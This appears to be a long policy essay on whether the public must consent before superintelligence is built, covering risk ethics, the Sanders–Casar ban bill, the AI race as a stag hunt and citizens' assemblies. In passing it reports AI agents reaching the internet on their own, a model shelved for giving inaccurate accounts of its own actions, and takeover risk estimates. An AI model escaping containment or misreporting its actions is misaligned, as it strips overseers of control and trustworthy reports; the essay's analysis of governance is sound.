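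Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, draws on an earlier essay by Thomson to argue that somebody takes, runs or imposes every risk, and that it matters whether I stake my own life or yours to make my fortune. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average, so minimising expected deaths would mean sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. He concludes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it.

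In Hohfeld's terms, this right is a claim, and consent is the power to release someone from the matching duty. If the public already has a claim against developers, developers need its consent before they start. This is why people who accept the argument want a prior consent rule and would not settle for a public veto.

Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, reach a similar conclusion from republican political theory, which objects to domination, or living at the mercy of someone else's decisions. They distinguish between the people who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. Those exposed may be dominated if they have no say, even if the people deciding happen to choose well.

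Häggström (2025) supports the second premise with a comparison in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A taxi driver reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may depend on OpenAI's releases.

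Häggström admits that the comparison leaves out how much good AI might do, and nobody knows the probability of disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate Shapira hosted on the Statement, the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if AI stays unregulated. His opponent, the policy analyst Dean Ball, put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent.

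The premise might hold even at Ball's figure. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Häggström is more cautious about such calculations, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything. He also warns against judging each model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction in return for the benefits of continued AI development. If every new release carried that risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

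The third premise looks plainly true of individual consent. It is more disputable for fair procedures, because legislatures could have banned this work and haven't. One answer is that a legislature does not authorise something by never considering it. Häggström thinks proper authorisation would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood it. In August 2025 he found that neither condition had been met.

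Some people accept most of this reasoning but do not support prohibition. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the long-term value of general intelligence is uncertain, even for the species that evolved it. It concludes that developers should have to show that the risks are manageable. An expert regulator could require this without consulting the public.

### Why people may drive without asking

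The first premise is too strong if "consent" means the consent of each person. Every driver slightly raises the risk of death for everyone in town, and every coal fire adds to the neighbours' risk of disease. Almost no technology could exist if everyone put at risk could refuse, because people would all block one another in what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

Hansson's own solution is to justify risks through exchanges that benefit everyone. Strangers' driving puts me at risk and does me no good, but I am allowed to put them at the same risk when I drive, and we all benefit from the arrangement. The exchange can also be less direct, as when I put up with fumes from a factory whose product I never buy, while people near another factory put up with fumes for something I use. Hansson adds a fairness test, because a system could leave manual workers with nearly all the danger and only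 slightly better off than they would be outside society. He concludes that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Frontier AI fits this rule badly because the public can't expose OpenAI to a matching risk. A signatory of the Statement complains in *The perpetual technological cage* that, without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains. Still, Hansson's rule doesn't require a vote, and a developer that shared the gains widely enough might satisfy it without consulting anyone. The argument for public consent needs another step, and the estimates from Shapira's debate suggest one. People can count traffic deaths and roughly check whether driving works to their advantage, but informed people's estimates of the danger from superintelligence differ by a factor of several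 thousand. Someone has to judge whether the gains justify the risk, and a company that profits from taking it is a poor choice.

That leaves two ways to repair the premise. The first is to require individual consent only for risks above some threshold of severity, which would exempt drivers and most power stations. But Hansson, following Robert Nozick, finds no basis in a theory of rights for setting that threshold. Worse, any one of eight billion people could then block superintelligence permanently, however safe it became. The second is to require "democratically legitimate collective consent" instead, as Häggström does, because he recognizes that individual vetoes would amount to a ban on any project of this size.

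Collective consent is the defensible version of this requirement. It still needs a rough threshold, but only to identify which activities require a public decision, and lawmakers routinely set such thresholds. Superintelligence would exceed almost any of them. Nobody could escape the danger by moving away. Compensation, which is much of what makes the risks of driving tolerable, would be impossible after an extinction. When Ball told Tegmark that developers would be liable for the damage, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case.

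This repair has a weakness, because people who lose a vote have not consented to anything. A vote of 60 to 40 to accept a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would hardly satisfy the 40. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that some things lie beyond the authority of any majority. He takes no position on what those things are, but risking the minority's survival is a fair candidate. This may be the best defence of the Statement's first condition. If scientists must agree on safety before the public is asked, the losers of the vote face a much smaller risk. The public would then be deciding mostly whether it wants the change, which majorities normally settle.

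### Whose consent counts

If the consent is collective, someone has to specify which group must give it. Under the all-affected principle, people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) connects this principle to a maxim from Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all.

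Goodin explains that electorates have usually followed borders because neighbours used to be the people who affected one another most often, most deeply and in the most ways. Distance was only a rough proxy for those effects. States and companies now affect people on other continents, and he argues that those people should have a vote on the matters that affect them. He proposes a higher tier of government with limited powers, elected by everyone whom another state's policies affect or bind. Local voters would still decide local matters.

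*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's broad reading of the all-affected principle as the only coherent one, but finds that the principle then can't define an electorate, which was its original purpose. Song argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that the deciding public should be the members of a state, because theories based on affected interests pay too little attention to the conditions democracy needs. Vagueness about who is affected matters less for AI than for trade or farm subsidies, because a risk of human extinction affects everyone on any reading of the principle. Song's objection is harder to answer, since no world electorate exists, and a global vote would have to include countries whose governments don't allow free elections.

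Equal votes would need some defence too. Goodin thinks one person, one vote is fair when a body decides many different issues, because people's stakes even out across them. That argument would not apply to a body that ruled only on AI. Everyone has about the same stake in survival, but a patient with an incurable disease has more to gain from rapid progress than most people, and a translator may have more to lose.

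A national vote is more realistic, but it can only give or withhold that nation's consent. If Americans vote no, they impose no extinction risk on anyone else, but if they vote yes, they accept the risk on behalf of Australians who had no vote. Requiring separate approval from every country would give each one a veto, and such rules are biased towards false stops. At the 5 per cent error rate used for the ten legislatures, 190 countries would be almost certain to produce at least one mistaken refusal. A single world vote would avoid that problem, but until one can be held, a national yes vote can at best satisfy part of the moral argument.

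Children are affected but can't vote, and people who don't exist yet can't be asked at all. Häggström notes Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ potential future people on Earth, which would make a one-in-a-million risk of extinction equivalent to ten billion expected deaths. He now considers that calculation unnecessary, since the danger to people already alive is reason enough. If voters are deciding for children, they are acting more like guardians than like people consenting for themselves. A guardian may accept a risky operation for a child's own good, but may not risk the child's life for somebody else's profit.

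The Declaration makes a similar point in its clause on "societal lock-in", under which AI development must not irreversibly limit people's control over their future. Building might take away later voters' freedom to choose differently, which waiting would preserve. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority before going ahead, though waiting also harms people, including children whom a faster cure would have saved.

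### Dean Ball's objection

Soon after the Statement appeared, Ball objected that it names no procedure for carrying out the ban, and that any real procedure "would not feel nice to sign". He had helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and has since moved to OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) describes the team's task as working out how to restructure free society so as to preserve individual rights and agency.

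Ball explained why in Shapira's debate. A ban needs a legal definition, and a plausible one would cover systems most people would welcome, such as an AI that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics and speeds up science. He expected such an AI by about 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily be dangerous. He feared that in practice legislators would allow the next model and ban the one after it. Scientists would have to build at least large parts of the banned system to learn whether it was safe, so the law would license a chosen group to do the research, perhaps a global cartel of governments. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball's own worst fear is tyranny, and he thinks licensing makes it more likely.

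In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, collects the exchange that followed and applies Ball's test to the status quo. Without a ban, he argues, the policy is to build superintelligence about as soon as anyone can, which isn't a nice thing to sign either. He rejects the idea that the only alternative is a world body with unchecked power. He says the Statement is meant to create common knowledge, so that people who oppose a race can see how many others do. The writer Scott Alexander also defended stating a goal before drafting the means. Ball partly accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery, but said the "until" worried him and he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the conditions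 were there to win over people like Ball.

Ball is right that the Statement contains no procedure, and its defenders mostly agree. Others have tried to supply one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until the safeguards exist. It concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. The proposal answers the objection that nobody can describe a procedure, but these drawbacks lend some support to the claim that people won't like it.

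Amodei's point about research is more troubling for the first condition, scientific consensus. Scientists could still study the weaker models that the Statement doesn't ban. But Amodei objected to the 2023 pause letter on the grounds that weak models had taught people little about controlling strong ones. If the same is true of models just below the ban's threshold, scientists may never reach the consensus needed to lift it.

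Tegmark's proposal avoids the problem of definition. An agency like the US Food and Drug Administration would list harms that society won't accept, and each developer would have to persuade independent experts that its system was unlikely to cause them. He compared this with nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. Stuart Russell, another signatory, likewise said in the institute's announcement that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. These readings are far more workable than the Statement, largely because they drop its second condition and let experts decide instead of the public.

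Ball would distrust the public's role in any case. He told Tegmark that he wouldn't much fear a panel that voted only on whether a model might take over the world, but he feared that one including trade unions and other interested groups might block a harmless and useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen.

People asked to vote on the risk of extinction can still vote based on their jobs. How serious a problem this is depends on which argument for consent one accepts. For Lazar and Pascal, losing one's job is a good reason to vote no, because the vote is about what kind of society people want. The argument from imposed risk gives less support for voting on that basis, since it requires consent only for grave dangers, and societies have never required consent before a competitor puts somebody out of work.

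### What would count as "strong public buy-in"

The Statement gives no number, method or deadline for its second condition, and doesn't say which country's public it means. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, "from fire to the printing press", had ever met both conditions. Probably few would have, but the answer depends heavily on how you measure buy-in.

The institute itself has used a poll. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, adding that the institute had. In its poll of Americans, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence before scientists agreed that it was safe. A poll is cheap, and pollsters could repeat it in many countries. But it would give great power to whoever wrote the question, and respondents can answer without having thought about the subject before. Support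 of 55 per cent in March might also fall to 48 per cent by June, and the Statement doesn't say whether the ban would then return.

If passing a statute counted as public buy-in, it would be clear whether and when buy-in had been achieved. In the United States, that would take majorities in both houses of Congress, usually with 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. But legislators might approve superintelligence against the wishes of most voters, or in a few lines of a large budget bill. The prohibition would presumably also be a statute, so a later Congress could repeal it without meeting either condition.

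A referendum comes closest to the ordinary meaning of consent, because people would vote on the question itself. The US Constitution provides for no national referendum, so Americans would need a new procedure. Turnout could also change the result. Suppose that in an electorate of 1,000 people, 520 favour going ahead, 300 are opposed and 180 are unsure. A poll would show a comfortable lead for yes, but if 45 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of opponents vote, and the unsure stay at home, the referendum fails by 240 votes to 234.

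"Strong" presumably means more than a narrow majority. If it means two thirds, a rule requiring prior consent would let a little over a third of voters keep superintelligence illegal indefinitely. People who think the risk is grave will see that as a reasonable safeguard, while Ball would consider it the halt he warned about.

Companies would also try to win the vote. Kokotajlo recalls people at OpenAI saying that they needed "to sell the public on AGI", or the public would be angry and not let them build it. A successful advertising campaign could satisfy any of these measures. Medical ethics has a stricter standard, under which a patient's agreement counts only if the doctor has explained the risks. A prior consent rule could apply the same standard by requiring developers to publish their own estimates of the danger before the vote.

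## The case for leaving the power with elected governments

Many people who want to stop frontier AI would leave the decision to an elected legislature, or an agency that answers to elected officials, rather than hold a public vote. They consider a pause ordered this way democratic and think citizens need no new right. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, take roughly this position. On 3 September 2026, they announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders said in his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", but the bill would leave the decision to Congress and a new federal department.

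### Why legislatures and agencies

Voters already elect legislators to decide on war, taxes and dangerous drugs, and can later vote them out. Robert Goodin defends equal votes on the grounds that people's stakes even out across many issues. That reasoning favours a legislature, which decides many issues, over a referendum on AI alone. Legislators can also amend a proposal, for instance by adding support for workers who lose their jobs, while voters in a referendum can only accept or reject it.

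Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison suits his case for leaving the power with elected governments, because food trucks are regulated without referendums. An elected body passes hygiene rules and inspectors enforce them.

Agencies can also read evidence that the public can't safely see. The case for stopping a model may rest on unfixed security holes, methods for making a pathogen or a developer's trade secrets, and publishing these before a vote could cause the harm the vote was meant to prevent. Even developers can be slow to notice trouble. Sanders's office says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had gotten onto the internet on their own. Voters who depend on company announcements would have found out even later.

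Agencies can also act quickly. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June, whereas the specimen clause allows 90 days just to organise a ballot.

The June order also shows the weakness of relying on an agency, because officials had to use an export law meant for other purposes. An agency has only the authority that a statute gives it, and Congress is slow to grant more. The case for leaving the power with elected governments therefore depends on Congress passing a law before an emergency. The Sanders–Casar bill is the most ambitious attempt so far.

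### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Some AI company employees, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Both versions have stayed in committee and will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Sanders intends to reintroduce the legislation then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will control both houses, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding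 a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test is much easier to meet than the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which requires "essentially all" rather than "most". The second might apply to a system that was mediocre at most things but excellent at breaking into military networks.

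The sponsors narrowed the first test before they introduced the bill. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. The change could have affected OpenAI's Astra model, which was released on the same day as the summary and which Greg Brockman said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A system that only equalled humans could have been illegal under the summary, but the first test in the introduced bill would not cover it. Regulators would still have to decide which domains count, and whether to compare a system with an ordinary person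 or an expert.

Another part of the ban could apply long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Some current models arguably qualify, including GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved partly because it gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. If a court read the list literally, the permanent ban could cover models that companies already have.

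The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the compute threshold in California's SB 53. The head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The ban on modification may be a mistake. Developers often fix a dangerous flaw in a released model by training the model further. Without an exemption for repairs, they would have to leave the flaw in place or withdraw the model.

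The pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. These conditions concern only whether the regulator is ready, so nobody would have to show that AI had become safer. They also give the president a lot of control over the length of the pause. A president could prolong it by leaving senior posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. "Fully staffed" is a poor legal test, since large departments nearly always have vacancies.

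After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The charter and approval requirements would be a prior consent rule, with the department consenting on the public's behalf.

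Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals acting outside any company. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and the assets and intellectual property involved, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

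Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk that one knows about. This standard is sensible when developers can't be sure what a training run will produce, because it protects a company that tested carefully and was surprised. But it could also discourage employees from writing down their fears, since an email describing them would be good evidence that their managers knew of the risk.

Finally, the department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors also want export controls and coordination with allies. The American ban and pause would not depend on any agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause without one. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to confront the risks, called for "a more measured approach"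 and did not endorse the ban.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objected that banning more capable AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. This objection applies more to the ban than to the pause, because a pause delays those benefits while a permanent ban gives up whatever only superintelligence could provide. The bill also has no procedure for lifting the ban if scientists later learn how to build superintelligence safely.

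### How each stop would end

Sanders had already proposed a different kind of halt in March, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would ban building or upgrading AI data centres. The ban covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors. These bills will also lapse in January.

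The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed further laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and ensure that the public shares the wealth AI creates. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Affected communities could approve or reject each centre. This is the closest either of Sanders's bills comes to a direct public right, though the text doesn't specify whether a community would decide by popular vote or through its local council.

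Even then, one of the new laws would have to expressly end the moratorium, so construction would stay illegal until Congress voted to allow it. This requirement would prevent a long argument in court. Without it, a data-centre company could claim that some later AI law had met the conditions, and a judge would have to decide whether that law really "ensured" that workers benefited.

A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. But most bills, including a repeal, need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could usually block it.

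The bill's export clause would block exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those Congress must pass to end the moratorium. The United States has no such laws yet, and hardly any other country could meet all the requirements, so the clause would cut most of the world off from new American AI hardware.

A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would reverse the burden of proof. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Court review would protect developers from an order as poorly explained as the one Anthropic received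 in June, but "imminent" is a demanding test. A model could be likely to help build a dangerous successor within two years and still not pose an imminent risk.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, falls somewhere between these approaches. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they complied with the programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. To meet that condition, a developer would have to cooperate, for example by handing over details of how it trained the system, but apparently would not have to prove that the system was safe.

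| Proposal | Who starts the stop | Who can end it | Who bears the burden of proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Act: superintelligence | Congress | Congress, by repealing the ban | Nobody, since no evidence would lift the ban |
| Ban Act: pause on advanced AI | Congress | The new department, once it has staff and rules | Nobody during the pause; developers afterwards |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Congress | Congress, by a later law | Supporters of building, who must win a vote |
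| Anthropic's draft | The government, if a court agrees | Depends on the court's order | The government |

The last column matters most when the evidence is unclear, because whoever bears the burden of proof then loses. In such a case, the model would remain available under Anthropic's draft, while the department could keep it off the market under the Ban Act's licensing system. Unclear cases will probably be common, because informed people's estimates of the danger differ widely.

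In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. According to the findings in the data-centre bill, he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and a body they all trusted might be able to confirm that. Whether such a slowdown would count as democratic depends on who appoints the body's members and whether elected officials can overrule them. If the developers appoint them, the arrangement would have much the same weakness as OpenAI's proposed agreement among laboratories.

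### Lobbyists, presidents and later majorities

Lobbying is a worry because companies know exactly which officials to persuade. Anthropic, for example, offered Congress a draft of a law that would regulate Anthropic, among others. Regulators can also come to see things as the industry does, a problem known as capture. The risk is unusually high in AI because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them, and a new department would have to hire some of them.

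If voters made the decision, the companies could still influence it by spending their lobbying money on advertising. Lobbying a legislature may be easier to expose. After Politico published Anthropic's draft, the company said its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. In a referendum campaign, voters might never learn who had tested and paid for the slogans. But a company needs to persuade far fewer people to weaken a department's rule than to win a national vote, so the department would need strict limits on staff moving to and from the industry.

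Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary, raises the opposite concern, that politicians would control the department too closely. A cabinet department answers to the president, who could use it to approve a supporter's model and delay a critic's. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms would be harder to misuse this way, but it would also be less accountable to voters, since elections would barely affect it. People who want elected governments to hold this power because elections confer authority can't consistently support such a commission.

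Presidents and governors can also refuse to act. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide pause on data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

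A statute can deal with some of this by making the stop automatic. If the Ban Act were in force, a president who refused to set up the new department would only prolong the pause. But federal prosecutors answer to the president, who could tell them to ignore violations and could pardon anyone they convicted. Supporters of leaving the power with elected governments could let any resident enforce the statute, as the specimen clause does, but that would create a new right for citizens, which they had said was unnecessary.

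A later majority can also undo whatever an earlier one enacts. Supporters of representative government mostly consider this a virtue, because voters should be able to correct a mistaken ban. But if one Congress lifts a ban and a company then builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, the next Congress can't fix the problem by restoring the ban. If each new Congress had, for illustration, a 10 per cent chance of repealing the ban, the chance of at least one repeal over ten Congresses, or 20 years, would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo, but three quarters of the states would have to ratify it.

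Moratoria also have critics on the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (April 2026) calls the data-centre moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder. It argues that the AI boom requires deliberation and lasting democratic oversight, and that blocking construction is a tempting shortcut that would produce neither. It also argues that a moratorium would worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to prevent. For example, existing data centres, many of which large technology companies own, could become more valuable if nobody could build new ones.

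Sanders could reply that his moratorium is a way to get lasting controls, since he intends construction to resume only once Congress passes them. That works only if the companies want new data centres enough to accept the controls, and don't find it easier to lobby for a simple repeal. If Congress neither passes the controls nor repeals the moratorium, the moratorium continues and the public still has no say over the models running in existing centres. The Ban Act answers the criticism better because it would create a permanent regulator. But citizens would have no formal part in that regulator's decisions, and its advisory board would consist of AI experts.

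## The case for citizens' assemblies and referendums

Other supporters of a slowdown would give citizens the leading role. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that a citizens' assembly could slow frontier AI where companies and governments can't, provided the assembly represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who helped run a French citizens' convention, and Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

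Their essay appeared eleven days after Amodei's call to slow down. By then Altman and Musk had agreed with him, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international slowdown, but the race continued. Landemore and Tang think this is because the race among American companies is part of a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules, so ending the race with China would remove the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

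### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag would escape. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only after losing faith that the others will stay.

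In their version, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country gets by racing alone. The table gives illustrative values for each outcome, first for the United States and then for China.

| | China slows down | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

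If the United States expects China to slow down, its payoff is 4 for slowing down too and 3 for racing. If it expects China to race, its payoff is 2 for racing and 0 for slowing down. China faces the same payoffs. Two governments that would both rather slow down can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other.

Changing the 3s to 5s turns this into a prisoner's dilemma. Each country now does better by racing, whether the other holds back (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer 4. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking its own. Somebody has to punish cheating, which is why people who see a prisoner's dilemma often conclude that only a powerful world authority could slow AI down. In a stag hunt, each side only needs good reason to believe that the others are keeping to the agreement.

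The table also shows how good that reason must be. Let *q* be the chance that China slows down. The United States can expect 4*q* from slowing down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so slowing down is better when *q* is above two thirds. More players make this harder. If a company has eight rivals and each is 95 per cent likely to keep its word, the chance that all eight will is only 66 per cent, just under two thirds. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, slowing down is never better, whatever the value of *q*.

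Whether the real race is a stag hunt depends on what the players want, and the evidence from September is discouraging. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes that would put a 5 in the table. Beijing also rebuffed Amodei, but its refusal is harder to interpret, because a player who would like to cooperate but distrusts the others would refuse too. Amodei sounds more like that kind of player. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), he thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows.

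The disagreement may stem from different views of how dangerous winning is. Suppose that winning alone is worth 6 if all goes well and −94 if it ends in a catastrophe that also ruins the winner. If the chance of catastrophe is *r*, winning alone is worth 6 − 100*r* on average, which is less than the 4 from a shared slowdown only when *r* is above 2 per cent. A president who accepted Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01 per cent would see a prisoner's dilemma, and one who accepted the 10 per cent that many experts give would see a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang's remedy is for distrust, so it won't work on a government that doesn't believe in the danger.

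### A witness that rivals could trust

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires both verification, the technical means of checking that a pause is being kept, and a witness whom every side finds credible. They think verification has begun to take shape in the promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' reports can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

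An assembly chosen by lot might do better because nobody picks its members. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, explains in Stefanotti's podcast *Citizens Assemblies* that members can't be re-elected, so they have no campaigns to pay for and no donors to please, which removes much of the opening for lobbyists. But the lack of re-election also means that voters can't remove members who decide badly, as they can in an elected legislature.

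A global lottery would also produce an unfamiliar body. If its members matched the world's population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 40 Americans and 170 Chinese. Congress seems unlikely to accept it as a neutral observer of whether the United States was holding back. Giving the two countries equal numbers might help, but the assembly would then represent the two rivals more than humanity. Members from authoritarian countries might also fear punishment at home for what they said. The members could not inspect data centres themselves, so the assembly would still depend on evaluators for its facts. But it could choose those evaluators, question them in public and decide whether to believe them, which is more than rivals have now.

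The main precedent is a pilot assembly on climate that met online in 2021, alongside the UN summit in Glasgow. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye et al.) examines its difficulty connecting with the institutions that govern the climate. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that by March 2025 organisers were setting up a more lasting Global Citizens' Assembly, which would also start with climate. The assembly's supporters also back the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In September 2026 the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, which is far from judging whether a company such as OpenAI has kept to a limit on the speed of AI development.

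### How an assembly works

In 2024, Taiwan held a citizens' assembly on a harm caused by AI, following the usual steps. Advertisements with AI-generated likenesses of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, were cheating people out of millions of dollars. According to Tang's website *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers, asking what should be done. Thousands of people volunteered, and a second lottery picked 447 who together matched the country's demographics.

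The second draw can correct for age or region, but it can't fully correct for interest in the subject. Even 10,000 volunteers would be only 5 per cent of the people who got a message. Organisers reduce this bias by paying members and covering child and elder care, as *Reimagining Democracy for AI* recommends. They then give members briefing papers and let them question experts and people with a stake in the outcome.

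Members then deliberate, usually in small groups with a facilitator. The Taiwanese members met in 44 virtual rooms of about ten people. Software showed them transcripts, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Tang stresses that the AI only facilitated, and that members had to persuade the others in their room before an idea could go further.

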